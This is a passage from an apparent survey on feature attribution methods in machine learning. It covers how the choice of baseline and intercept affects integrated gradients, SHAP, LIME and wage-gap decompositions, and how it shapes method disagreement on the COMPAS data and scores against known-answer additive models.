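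Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method needs input invariance, which means its attributions should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. PatternAttribution passed all their tests because it relies on the covariance between inputs and output, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

Giving the same result on every scale is not enough to make an attribution good. If we apply PatternAttribution's rule to the courier's formula, and distance and parcel count vary independently and by equal amounts, distance gets 4/13 of every price and parcels get 9/13. An order of no parcels over 4 kilometres costs 18, and parcels get 12.5 of it even though there are none, so we learn little about the order from the attribution.

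### Carrying the baseline along

The obvious reply to the experiment is that anyone who converts the data should also convert the baseline. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state this as a property called affine scale invariance. Attributions must stay the same when someone replaces a feature x with cx + d in both the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. In their example, a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

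On the courier's new scale, the order with no parcels and no distance has a′ = 5. Distance then gets 2 × (9 − 5) = 8 and the offset is 10, as before. For the digits, converting the first network's zero baseline gives an image of −1s, which is black. The zero baseline failed because Kindermans and colleagues kept it at zero for the second network, where zero no longer means black. With the checkerboard, the converted baseline is the checkerboard itself, and integrated gradients again gives both networks the same map.

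Shifting or rescaling a feature never changes its integrated gradients attribution, provided the model is adjusted to compensate. The formula multiplies the difference between input and baseline by an average slope. A shift applied to both input and baseline cancels in the difference, and stretching the feature by c multiplies the difference by c and divides the slope by c. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this property for a family of path methods that includes the one behind integrated gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explicitly includes the adjustment to the model in its definition of the property.

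The property doesn't determine the method, let alone the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have to add a symmetry requirement to single out integrated gradients, even among methods whose paths never double back.

So the experiment is evidence against treating a vector of zeros as a neutral default, not against integrated gradients as such. This is a practical problem because a person who receives only the second network may not know about the shift. For the digits, they could recover the baseline from the data by taking the smallest value at each pixel across all the images. Every pixel is black in some image, so this would reproduce the checkerboard. Kindermans and colleagues mention a similar remedy, normalising the data to undo the shift, but they warn that it would not cover every transformation.

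Gradient times input has no baseline setting to convert. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, on a linear model, gradient times input gives the same attributions as layer-wise relevance propagation, and as integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and replacing one feature at a time if these three use zero as the baseline. After the courier's relabelling, all five methods would give 18 and 3, so agreement between methods does not protect against a badly placed zero.

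Moving a feature's zero point doesn't change its slope, but the slope serves a different purpose from the product of slope and value. Ancona and colleagues describe an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The slopes show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, while the products, 105,000 and 10,000, show that most of the capital comes from the first. If the investor instead records the first investment as the amount above 100,000 dollars, its product drops to 0 and the 105,000 becomes an intercept. The slopes stay the same, so the next dollar should still go into the second investment.

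### Why breakDown centres its contributions

Staniak and Biecek designed breakDown with changes of unit and origin in mind. For a linear model, they define a feature's attribution as its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They write that the coefficient times the feature's value is the most straightforward attribution, but that attributions are easier to interpret if they don't depend on the scale.

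Some data sets come with their features already centered. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to a well-known data set of 442 diabetes patients and got an intercept of 154.15, which is close to the average outcome because the data set gives every feature as a deviation from its mean. If body mass index and blood pressure were in their ordinary units, the intercept of the same model would be its prediction for a patient whose body mass index and blood pressure were both zero.

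Centring makes the offset depend on the population instead of the units. If the courier takes on more distant customers and the average trip grows from 3 to 5 kilometres, the attribution to distance for the 4-kilometre order changes from 2 to −2 and the offset rises from 22 to 26, though the price list is the same. This is easier to defend than a dependence on the units, because the order used to be longer than average and is now shorter.

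### The unexplained part of a pay gap

Social scientists ran into the same problem decades earlier. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced in separate papers in 1973, splits the difference in average pay between two groups. For men and women, the analyst fits a separate regression for each. If men's pay rates serve as the norm, the gap has two parts:

- explained = (men's average features − women's average features) × men's coefficients
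- unexplained = difference in intercepts + women's average features × differences in coefficients

Many studies use the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, cautions that it also contains the effects of anything relevant that the regressions leave out.

Suppose men earn 12 an hour plus 1 for each year of experience, and women earn 10 plus 0.8 per year. Men average 15 years and women 10, so average pay is 27 and 18, and the gap is 9. If everyone started work at 20, an analyst could use age instead of experience without changing a single predicted wage:

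| Feature | Explained | Unexplained, from intercepts | Unexplained, from slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of experience | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Age | 5 | −2 | 6 |

The explained and unexplained totals are 5 and 4 in both rows, but the men's intercept is 2 higher than the women's in the first row and 2 lower in the second. Jann gives the general rule: adding a constant to a feature shifts an amount from the intercept part to the slope part, equal to the constant times the difference between the two groups' slopes. Here that amount is 20 × 0.2 = 4.

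*On Decomposing the Wage Gap* (Jones, 1983), a comment on Blinder's method, called this division of the unexplained part "in most applications arbitrary and uninterpretable". The exception is a feature with a natural zero, such as years of experience. A new employee has zero years of experience, so the 2 in the first row is a gap in starting pay. A gap at age zero has no such interpretation, because nobody earns a wage at that age.

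The effect is substantial in real data. In Jann's example of 1,434 Swiss workers, men's intercept for log wages is 0.144 higher than women's, while the whole unexplained part, at women's average characteristics, is only 0.083. If he had counted only the years of education after the ninth, the intercepts would have differed by 0.093.

Jones and Kelley (1984), in *Decomposing Differences between Groups*, extend the objection to categories such as region, occupation and marital status. A regression omits one category and measures the others against it, so the intercept describes the omitted category. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, shows the consequences for a comparison of American professors' salaries. Men's salaries were 26.6 log points, or about 30 per cent, higher than women's. Differences in qualifications and other characteristics explained 17.6 points and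 left 9.0 unexplained.

| Omitted category | Unexplained, from intercepts | Unexplained, from degree type | Unexplained, all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced degree | 21.9 | −19.3 | 9.0 |
| PhD | 3.7 | −1.1 | 9.0 |

The intercept and the degree type together contribute 2.6 points in both rows. A reader who took the intercept as the core of the discrimination would get more than twice the unexplained total in one row and less than half of it in the other.

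Later work removes the dependence on the omitted category by making the coefficients of all the categories sum to zero. Jann notes that the result is the average over every choice of omitted category, and that it is still partly arbitrary, because one could weight the categories by size instead. If the gap is 20 in one category and 4 in another, equal weights give an intercept part of 12. If four fifths of the people are in the second category, weighting by size gives 7.2. In attribution terms, both are centred offsets, averaged over different baseline populations.

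Changing the units does not affect the totals, but changing the norm does. If women's pay rates are the norm in the experience example, the explained part of the gap is 4 and the unexplained part is 5. The method is still popular. Jann (2024) counts over 10,000 citations for each of the 1973 papers. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, still divide gaps into explained and unexplained parts, but replace the simple regressions with more flexible estimates.

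### Which offsets survive

An offset survives a change of units if its definition refers to a particular case or population, and not to the number zero. For the courier:

| What sets the offset | Distance recorded as a | Distance recorded as a + 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept of the formula or its tangent | 10 | 0 |
| Output when every recorded value is 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output for no parcels over no distance | 10 | 10 |
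| Average prediction | 22 | 22 |

Moving the zero point changes LIME's intercept if switching a feature off means writing a literal 0 into the data, but not if it means substituting the feature's average. The intercept also stays the same in the version with four bins, because the bin edges move with the data.

A network without biases cannot absorb an input shift in its first layer, so nobody can build the second digit network from one. Its offset is always 0, but what that zero means depends on the encoding the developers chose before training.

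## The COMPAS comparison: disagreement that follows the baseline

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary program that scores recently arrested people in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica collected several thousand of its scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and reported that the program was biased against black defendants. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) recounts that critics attacked both ProPublica's methodology and the claim that the scores depend explicitly on race. Because the program's workings are secret, researchers train their own models on the data and explain those instead.

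In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used the data to study what they named the disagreement problem. Attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently, and their users have no established way to choose between the rankings.

They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. All but one of the 25 thought they couldn't compare the sizes of attributions across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Part of their reason was a belief that SHAP values sum to the probability of the predicted class. This leaves out the offset, because the values sum to that probability minus the average prediction.

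One participant described two explanations of a loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other, which the participant called "a clear disagreement". By that standard, the courier's two lists, (8, 3) and (2, −3), also clearly disagree.

### Six methods, two families

For the main experiment, Krishna and colleagues used data on 4,937 defendants, with seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, degree of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. They trained models to predict whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high-risk or low-risk, rather than to forecast crime. A network with four hidden layers and a logistic regression each got 84 per cent of the test cases right.

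Krishna and colleagues then explained 1,482 test predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They compared every pair of methods on six measures, including the rank correlation over all seven features and the overlap in the five features with the largest attributions.

Scores on the overlap measure were relatively high, partly because two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Lists drawn at random share 71 per cent of their features on average. Rank correlation has no such floor, and it was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

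The gradient methods split into two families. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but every pairing across the two families disagreed strongly. This held for the logistic regression as well as the network, and for the logistic regression we can derive it without running anything. The model's output is

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇)

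where σ is the sigmoid, and the slope in feature i is p(1 − p)·wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for all seven features, so it can't affect their order or their signs. SmoothGrad averages this factor over noisy copies of the input, and the coefficients wᵢ come through unchanged. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by xᵢ. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero averages the same factor along the line from zero and also multiplies by wᵢxᵢ. One family therefore ranks features by wᵢ and the other by wᵢxᵢ, for every defendant.

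Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, because complex models are harder to approximate. That may be true of LIME, but it can't be the main explanation for the gradient methods, which disagree even on a model with eight parameters.

Practitioners in a second study had little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. Twenty-five participants compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent of those that involved it. They usually cited a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, or the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. They did not commonly cite a comparison of the baselines.

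### High correlations, different rankings

Koenen and Wright returned to the COMPAS data in 2024 to find out where the disagreement comes from. They converted the numerical features to z-scores, which measure each value in standard deviations from the mean, and gave every category its own column of zeros and ones. Their network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. They trained it on 80 per cent of the data, and it reached an F1 score of 74.36 per cent. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.)

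They measured agreement between two methods in three ways:

- For each feature, how strongly the two methods' attributions correlate across defendants.
- For each defendant, how strongly the two rankings of the features correlate.
- For each defendant, how far the two methods' top two features overlap.

Two methods could look almost interchangeable on the first measure and still disagree on the other two. Koenen and Wright trace this to the baselines. Their grouping of methods by what the attributions divide, mentioned earlier, also has a fourth group for slopes:

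| What the attributions divide | Baseline | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, since they are slopes | None | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| The output itself | Zero, implicitly | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| The difference from the output at a reference input | Chosen by the user | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| The difference from the average prediction | A distribution | Expected gradients, Deep SHAP |

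A user can move a method from one group to another by changing its baseline. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero belongs in practice with gradient times input, as Krishna and colleagues found.

### Four defendants

A made-up risk score shows how the first measure can give a different result from the other two. The score is 8 − 0.1 × age + 0.5 × priors, where priors is the number of earlier offences. Four defendants have an average age of 35, an average of 3 priors and an average score of 6. The table gives each defendant's attributions from a baseline of zero (offset 8) and from the average defendant (offset 6).

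| Defendant | Score | Age, from zero | Priors, from zero | Age, from average | Priors, from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years old, 0 priors | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 34 years old, 4 priors | 6.6 | −3.4 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 36 years old, 1 prior | 4.9 | −3.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 40 years old, 7 priors | 7.5 | −4.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

Age has the larger attribution for all four defendants when the baseline is zero, but priors do when the baseline is the average defendant. Yet each feature's attributions correlate perfectly between the two baselines across defendants.

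Changing the baseline added 3.5 to every age attribution and subtracted 1.5 from every priors attribution. In general, moving the baseline of a linear model from b to b′ adds wᵢ(bᵢ − b′ᵢ) to the attribution of feature i, which is the same for everybody because it doesn't depend on x. A correlation across people removes this constant, since it measures each feature's attributions from their own mean. But the ranking of features within one person can change, because each feature's attribution shifts by a different amount.

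The result also depends on whether the ranking uses signs. Krishna and colleagues picked their top features by absolute size, as the comparison above does. If we order the attributions from highest to lowest instead, priors come first for all four defendants with the zero baseline but for only two with the average baseline, so the two baselines agree on the top feature for half of the defendants.

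Z-scores remove some of this disagreement, because zero then stands for the average age and the average number of priors. In a network prepared like Koenen and Wright's, the categorical columns still cause disagreement. Suppose a column is 1 for men and 0 for women, its coefficient is 0.5, and 80 per cent of the defendants are men. With a baseline of zero, the column contributes 0.5 for a man and 0 for a woman. With the average as the baseline, it contributes 0.1 for a man and −0.4 for a woman, a shift of −0.4 for both. For a person with near-average age and priors, that shift is easily enough to change the order of the features.

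A high correlation across defendants is weak evidence that two methods agree. Correlation is unaffected by shifts and scale, so a method that doubled every attribution would correlate perfectly with the original. A low rank correlation is also weak evidence that two methods conflict, unless both use the same baseline.

### Changing the baseline and keeping the method

In Koenen and Wright's comparison, the method and the baseline often change together. Haug, Zürn and colleagues had already varied the baseline alone, using tabular data, in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021). They ran Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with six baselines each on five data sets, ranging from COMPAS, with 7,214 people and 11 features, to a set of 10,299 motion-sensor recordings with 561 features. They used Kernel SHAP to explain a support vector machine and the other three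 methods to explain a neural network with one hidden layer, which they kept small because deeper networks tend to dampen noise in the input.

They scored each combination by replacing the top K per cent of features, ranked by attribution, with random noise and recording how far the model's F1 score fell. A steep fall means that the model needs those features.

| Baseline | What it supplies | Result over the five data sets |
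| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | A fixed value, such as zero | Competitive |
| Blurred | The input, with each feature smoothed towards its neighbours | Almost identical to constant |
| Expectation | A sample of the training data | Good |
| Gaussian | The input plus random noise | Good |
| Uniform | Random values from each feature's valid range | Often struggled to beat a random control |
| Maximum distance | The case furthest from the input | Often struggled to beat a random control |

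Haug and colleagues found no baseline that was best everywhere. They suggest that attributions identify the important features better when the baseline resembles the data. Random values from each feature's range can describe a person who is very unlikely to exist, and the furthest case may be an outlier, so neither baseline is sure to resemble the data.

The similar results for the constant and expectation baselines may have a simpler cause. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero is the average value of each. They coded the categorical features as integers, so zero there is whichever category received that code. They note that such a zero doesn't represent a missing value, although leaving out the categorical features made no noticeable difference to their COMPAS results.

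Like any noise centred on the input, the Gaussian baseline leaves little output to divide among the features, but the test uses only their ranking and so doesn't account for this. The test does show that one method, on one model, can pick out useful features with one baseline and near-useless ones with another. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, counts such variation between the settings of a single method as part of the disagreement problem.

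### Where the shift isn't constant

The shift is the same for everybody only if the model is close to a sum of separate effects. When the courier charges 10 plus 2 per parcel-kilometre, integrated gradients divides the price of two orders as follows:

| Order | Distance and parcels, from zero | Distance and parcels, from the average order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 km, 1 parcel | 4 and 4 | 3 and −7 |
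| 2 km, 3 parcels | 6 and 6 | −5 and 5 |

Changing the baseline from zero to the average order lowers the attribution for distance by 1 in the first order (from 4 to 3) and by 11 in the second (from 6 to −5). This reverses which order has the higher attribution for distance.

High correlations across defendants therefore suggest that the network is almost additive in the COMPAS features. This is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' experiment, where logistic regression, which adds up the features before its sigmoid, matched the network's accuracy. Koenen and Wright's first measure would probably give much worse results on a model with strong interactions. They name interactions and correlated features as limits of their analysis.

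Correlated features are common in the full COMPAS data. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports strong correlations among the dates, including jail entry and release dates, and between age and the score for violent reoffending. A method that fills in each missing date from another defendant's record can create a record in which the release date is earlier than the arrest date, and the attribution then uses the model's output for that impossible record.

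This kind of disagreement can arise without interactions. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, gives the example of a feature x₄ that enters the model only as 2x₄ but is correlated with another feature, x₃. The marginal approach gives x₄ exactly that linear term, while the conditional approach adds a curved term because the value of x₄ carries information about x₃. The offset is the same for both approaches, as in the earlier SHAP example.

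Plain gradients don't fit the account, because they have no baseline to change. In the made-up risk score, the gradient is −0.1 for age and 0.5 for priors for every defendant, so the correlation of either with another method's attributions is undefined. Priors have the steeper slope only because the score counts age in years. If it counted age in decades, the slope for age would be −1, which is steeper than the slope for priors. As in the investor example, the slope for priors gives the effect of one more offence, not the contribution of the offences already on record.

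### What a stated baseline settles

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Under one item, a study reports its baseline or distribution of baselines, with the number of samples drawn from it. Under another, it reports its value function, the rule for what replaces an absent feature. The remaining items cover the model and the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error, two kinds of quality test and the known failure modes. Sarpong and Commey describe the list as a proposal, not a standard the field has adopted.

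Sarpong and Commey also set out steps for handling a disagreement. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares the value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's numerical error. She should report that the methods disagree in substance only if they match on all of these points. Most of the conflicts in Krishna and colleagues' experiment would fail one of the early checks. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if plain gradients and Kernel SHAP agreed, since they compute different quantities. They count a result that changes with the baseline as a failure only when a study hides the baseline or presents its attribution as the only correct one.

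This is a sensible rule for researchers. For the four defendants, it would turn an apparent conflict over age and priors into two labeled answers, one relative to a newborn with no record and the other relative to the average defendant.

The checklist doesn't require the offset itself. Sarpong and Commey give two sample reports, one for a credit model and one for an image classifier, and neither includes the model's output at the baseline. Anyone with the model can compute that output, but a defendant who receives only the list of attributions can't. Unless he knows the baseline output is 6, he can't tell that his attributions of −0.1 and −1.0 explain the drop from 6 to 4.9.

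Stating a baseline also doesn't help anyone choose one. *Partial Order in Chaos* uses integrated gradients to explain one defendant's predicted score, with another defendant as the baseline, a man with three priors and a low COMPAS score. That baseline is reasonable for explaining why the program treated the two men differently. A judge asking why a score is high in general would need a different one, and the choice can determine whether race appears near the top of the list. The choice depends partly on what counts as a fair comparison, which no reporting rule can settle.

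Methods that use the same baseline can still disagree over interactions, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. *GRANITE* separates this source of disagreement from differences in how methods treat absent features.

The choice of model is another source of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of model that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 data sets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0 per cent they had none in common. On census data, at least one top-three feature differed for 99.5 per cent of the 200 people whom a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees classified identically. When sex was in the top three for the logistic regression but not for the trees, only an audit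 of the logistic regression would have flagged possible discrimination. A shared baseline wouldn't remove this difference, because each model has its own average prediction for the people in the baseline, and two models that put a person in the same class can still give different probabilities.

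## Tests with known answers: keeping or removing the intercept

A researcher can read every true contribution off an additive model and check an attribution against it, because the model's output is a sum of separate effects, each computed from one feature or a small group of features. The courier's f = 10 + 2a + 3b is an additive model, with the effects 2a and 3b. Researchers can't check the COMPAS attributions this way, because nobody knows what a trained network does with a defendant's age or prior offences.

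### Where the 10 belongs

The known answer is incomplete because the prices determine the slope of each effect but not its starting level. The courier could write its tariff as (10 + 2a) + 3b, as 2a + (10 + 3b), or even as (2a + 110) + (3b − 100) without changing the price of any order. A constant can move from one effect to another, or into the intercept, without changing any prediction.

Statisticians usually settle this by requiring each effect to average zero over the data. With an average order of 3 kilometres and 2 parcels, the tariff becomes

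f = 22 + 2(a − 3) + 3(b − 2)

For the order of one parcel over 4 kilometres, the true effects are then 2 and −3. SHAP gives the same attributions, because in any additive model of single features, the marginal approach gives each feature its effect minus that effect's average.

By this convention, an attribution of (8, 3) is wrong by 6 on each feature. But *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficient times the feature's value a natural local attribution for linear regression, which would make (8, 3) right and (2, −3) wrong. The linear model in that paper has no intercept to place. The courier example does, so a test that doesn't align the constants first will favor whichever method shares its convention.

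Interactions make the gap wider. The tariff 10 + 2ab can also be written as

2(a − 3)(b − 2) + 4a + 6b − 2

In the first form, distance has no effect of its own, and in the second it has an effect of 4 per kilometre. Both forms give the same prices, so the "true effect of distance" depends on how someone chose to write the formula.

### Five explainers and their answer key

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran the largest test of this kind discussed here. They generated 2,000 random formulas from operations such as squares, logarithms and products, with 2 to 1,024 features, some of which the formula ignored. They also used real data to train generalised additive models (GAMs), in which each effect is a smooth curve, and additive neural networks that compute each effect with a separate small network.

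Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested three other explainers:

- PDP (partial dependence plots) holds one feature at its value and averages the model's output over the data.
- MAPLE fits a linear model to the data, giving more weight to cases that a random forest groups with the input.
- SHAPR is a version of SHAP that uses the conditional approach.

The true contribution of an effect is its value at the input. When an effect involves several features, Carmichael and Scheirer link all the effects that share a feature and compare only the total for each linked group. For 10 + 2ab, they would compare the sum for distance and parcels. This avoids the ambiguity between the two ways of writing the tariff, but it gives splits of (4, 4) and (8, 0) the same score. So they also report how finely the groups match, a number that for LIME and SHAP ranges from 0.98 on Boston house prices to 0.5 on images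 of digits.

They treat the constants differently for different explainers. For SHAP, they add the average of the true contributions back to each group, because SHAP's attributions are relative to an average. For LIME and MAPLE, they convert LIME's coefficients to the original units, then multiply each explainer's coefficients by the feature values. They do not assign the fitted intercept to any feature. They describe no correction for PDP.

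Some adjustment was necessary. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier studies for scoring SHAP against the coefficients of a linear model. The courier's coefficients are 2 and 3, so scoring against them would count SHAP's −3 for parcels as having the wrong sign. In an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) raise a similar objection to using slopes as the truth, since a feature with a negative slope can still make a positive contribution.

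The table gives their results on real data as cosine distances. The distance is 0 when two lists of contributions point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The FICO dataset consists of applications for home-equity credit.

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
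| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP also did best on the random formulas, although every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME explained 39 per cent of the formulas, compared with 91 per cent for SHAP, and Carmichael and Scheirer note that the large formulas LIME did explain were simpler.

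### SHAP's correction came from the answer key

SHAP's errors are tiny, as the theory predicts. In an additive model, exact Shapley values for a group of linked features sum to the group's true contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add back that average, computed from the true contributions, so only numerical error can remain.

LIME and MAPLE get no such correction. For example, one of the random formulas includes the effect eˣ, which equals 1 at x = 0. LIME's attribution there is a coefficient times 0, which is 0 however well the surrogate fits, because the missing 1 is in the intercept. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of eˣ is about 1.175, so SHAP's attribution is 1 − 1.175 = −0.175. Adding the average back gives exactly 1.

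LIME's score can even change when the model doesn't. For the courier's order, LIME gets 8 and 3 by the coefficient-times-value rule, and its error depends on where the tariff puts the 10:

| Tariff | True contributions | LIME's cosine distance | SHAP's, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kept separate | 8, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 included in distance | 18, 3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 included in parcels | 8, 13 | 0.21 | 0 |

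This may partly explain why LIME's error on COMPAS was 0.781 for the GAM but only 0.062 for the network. The two models' effects can contain different constants, and SHAP, the only explainer whose constants came from the ground truth, did about equally well on both models. The paper gives no scores with every explainer centred the same way, so we can't tell from its table how much of SHAP's lead is due to the constants.

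PDP has a worse problem if its curves go into the comparison as they are. Each value includes the average of everything else, so the courier's order would get 24 for distance and 19 for parcels, which add up to 43 when the price is only 21.

Carmichael and Scheirer did see errors of this kind. In their plots of single effects, some explained curves have the right shape but the wrong height, such as the curve for the effect of highway access on Boston house prices. They warn that this matters because many tools rank features by the size of their contributions.

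Other errors involved more than constants. One feature in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in a town. MAPLE failed to detect this feature's effect on the network's predicted prices, and LIME reproduced only the effect's average. Someone checking the model for discrimination would have learned little from either method.

They were surprised that SHAPR, which is meant to improve on SHAP, did worse. On the Boston data, this could be because the true contributions come from the model's own formula, which credits a feature only for its own effect, while SHAPR's conditional approach also credits it for what it reveals about correlated features. This can't explain the results for the random formulas, where the features are independent and the two approaches should agree, so SHAPR's errors there must come from estimation.

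### One effect, several scores

How much a misplaced constant costs a method depends on the score. Consider orders of 2, 3 and 4 kilometres. The distance effects are 4, 6 and 8 when measured from zero, and −2, 0 and 2 when measured from the average of 3 kilometres. If a researcher takes the first list as the truth and the second as the attributions:

| Score | As they stand | After centring both lists |
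| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.26 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error | 6 | 0 |
| R-squared | −12.5 | 1 |

The constant doesn't affect correlation, as with the four defendants. Cosine similarity is similar to correlation, but it uses each value's distance from zero instead of from the list's mean. Here it is 8 / √(116 × 8) = 0.26, even though the attributions correctly rise by 2 per kilometre. The error of 6 is the average distance, 3, times the price per kilometre.

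R-squared is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared variation of the truth around its mean, which here is 1 − 108/8 = −12.5. People also use the name for the squared correlation, which would be 1 here. A paper that reports an R-squared between true and estimated contributions should therefore give the formula.

Carmichael and Scheirer score each effect by dividing its error by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. In the courier example, the distance effect has the right shape but the wrong average, and its score is 6/2 = 3. LIME scored almost the same, 3.04, on the Boston feature derived from the proportion of Black residents, where it got the average right but the shape wrong.

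The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance also reversed the order of LIME and MAPLE on the random formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer say that whether direction or magnitude matters more depends on the application. That is true if the two lists of attributions are measured from the same baseline, but if the baselines differ, a constant can change the direction as well as the magnitude.

### One correction for each feature

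Subtracting each method's offset from the output doesn't make two lists of attributions comparable. For the courier's order, the subtraction leaves 11 for one method and −1 for the other, and their attributions, (8, 3) and (2, −3), already sum to those values.

The difference of 12 between the offsets is spread over the features, but the offsets alone don't determine how it is split. Here each feature happens to account for 6. If customers sent 4 parcels on average, the offsets would differ by 18, with 6 from distance and 12 from parcels.

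Making attributions comparable therefore requires one correction per feature. A researcher can run both methods on the same set of cases and, for each method, subtract each feature's average attribution from its individual attributions. In a linear model, this removes the difference exactly. A customer with a single explanation can't do this, because the averages require a set of cases.

When features interact, centring does not make attributions from different baselines comparable. Under the tariff 10 + 2ab, integrated gradients gives distance 4 and 6 for the two orders discussed earlier when the baseline is zero, and 3 and −5 when it is the average order. Centring over those two orders changes these attributions to −1 and 1 from zero, and 4 and −4 from the average. The choice of baseline therefore changes which order has the larger distance effect, and adding a constant to either set of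 attributions cannot fix this. The only remedy is to run both methods from the same baseline.

### R-squared without an intercept

A different trap awaits anyone who judges a surrogate by how well it fits the model's outputs. Suppose the model returns 20, 21 and 22 for three inputs, and the surrogate returns 21 for all of them. The surrogate has learned nothing about what makes the outputs differ, and the usual formula gives it an R-squared of 0:

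1 − (1 + 0 + 1) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 0

Many statistics packages switch to another formula when the user fits a regression without an intercept. They measure the variation of the outputs from zero instead of from their mean:

1 − (1 + 0 + 1) / (20² + 21² + 22²) = 0.998

The second formula compares the surrogate with a model that always predicts zero. When the outputs are far from zero, almost any surrogate does better than that. A surrogate without an intercept can produce the constant prediction if some feature has the same value in all three inputs. That feature then gets an attribution of 21 and the surrogate gets a nearly perfect score, although the feature can't explain any difference between the outputs.

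Dropping the intercept from the surrogate for the courier's order raised its slopes from 8 and 3 to 14.67 and 9.67. With the intercept, both formulas give an R-squared of 1. Without the intercept, the usual formula gives −0.83, so the surrogate does worse than guessing the average price. The formula for fits without an intercept gives 0.87, which many people would accept. Even with a flat charge of 10, where neither feature affects the price, that formula gives 0.67 for the fit without an intercept.

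A higher R-squared after dropping the intercept is therefore not evidence of a better explanation. A fair comparison uses the same R-squared formula for both fits, or reports the squared error in the units of the output.

### Faithfulness measures built on changes

Additive models are rare in practice, so most studies score attributions against the model's behaviour instead. Researchers change some features, observe the output and check whether the attributions predicted the result. This score is usually called faithfulness. Whether an offset affects the score depends mainly on whether the score is calculated from changes in the output or from the output itself.

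Ancona and colleagues propose a property called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions of those features sum to the change in output from setting them to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. They prove that none of the methods they study can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent an interaction.

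Since no method passes, the paper measures how close each one comes. For a given n, it draws 100 random sets of n features from an input, computes the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output, and averages the correlations over about a thousand inputs. Removing one feature at a time did best for small sets, but its correlation declined as the sets grew, and integrated gradients did better for large sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods scored almost perfectly because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

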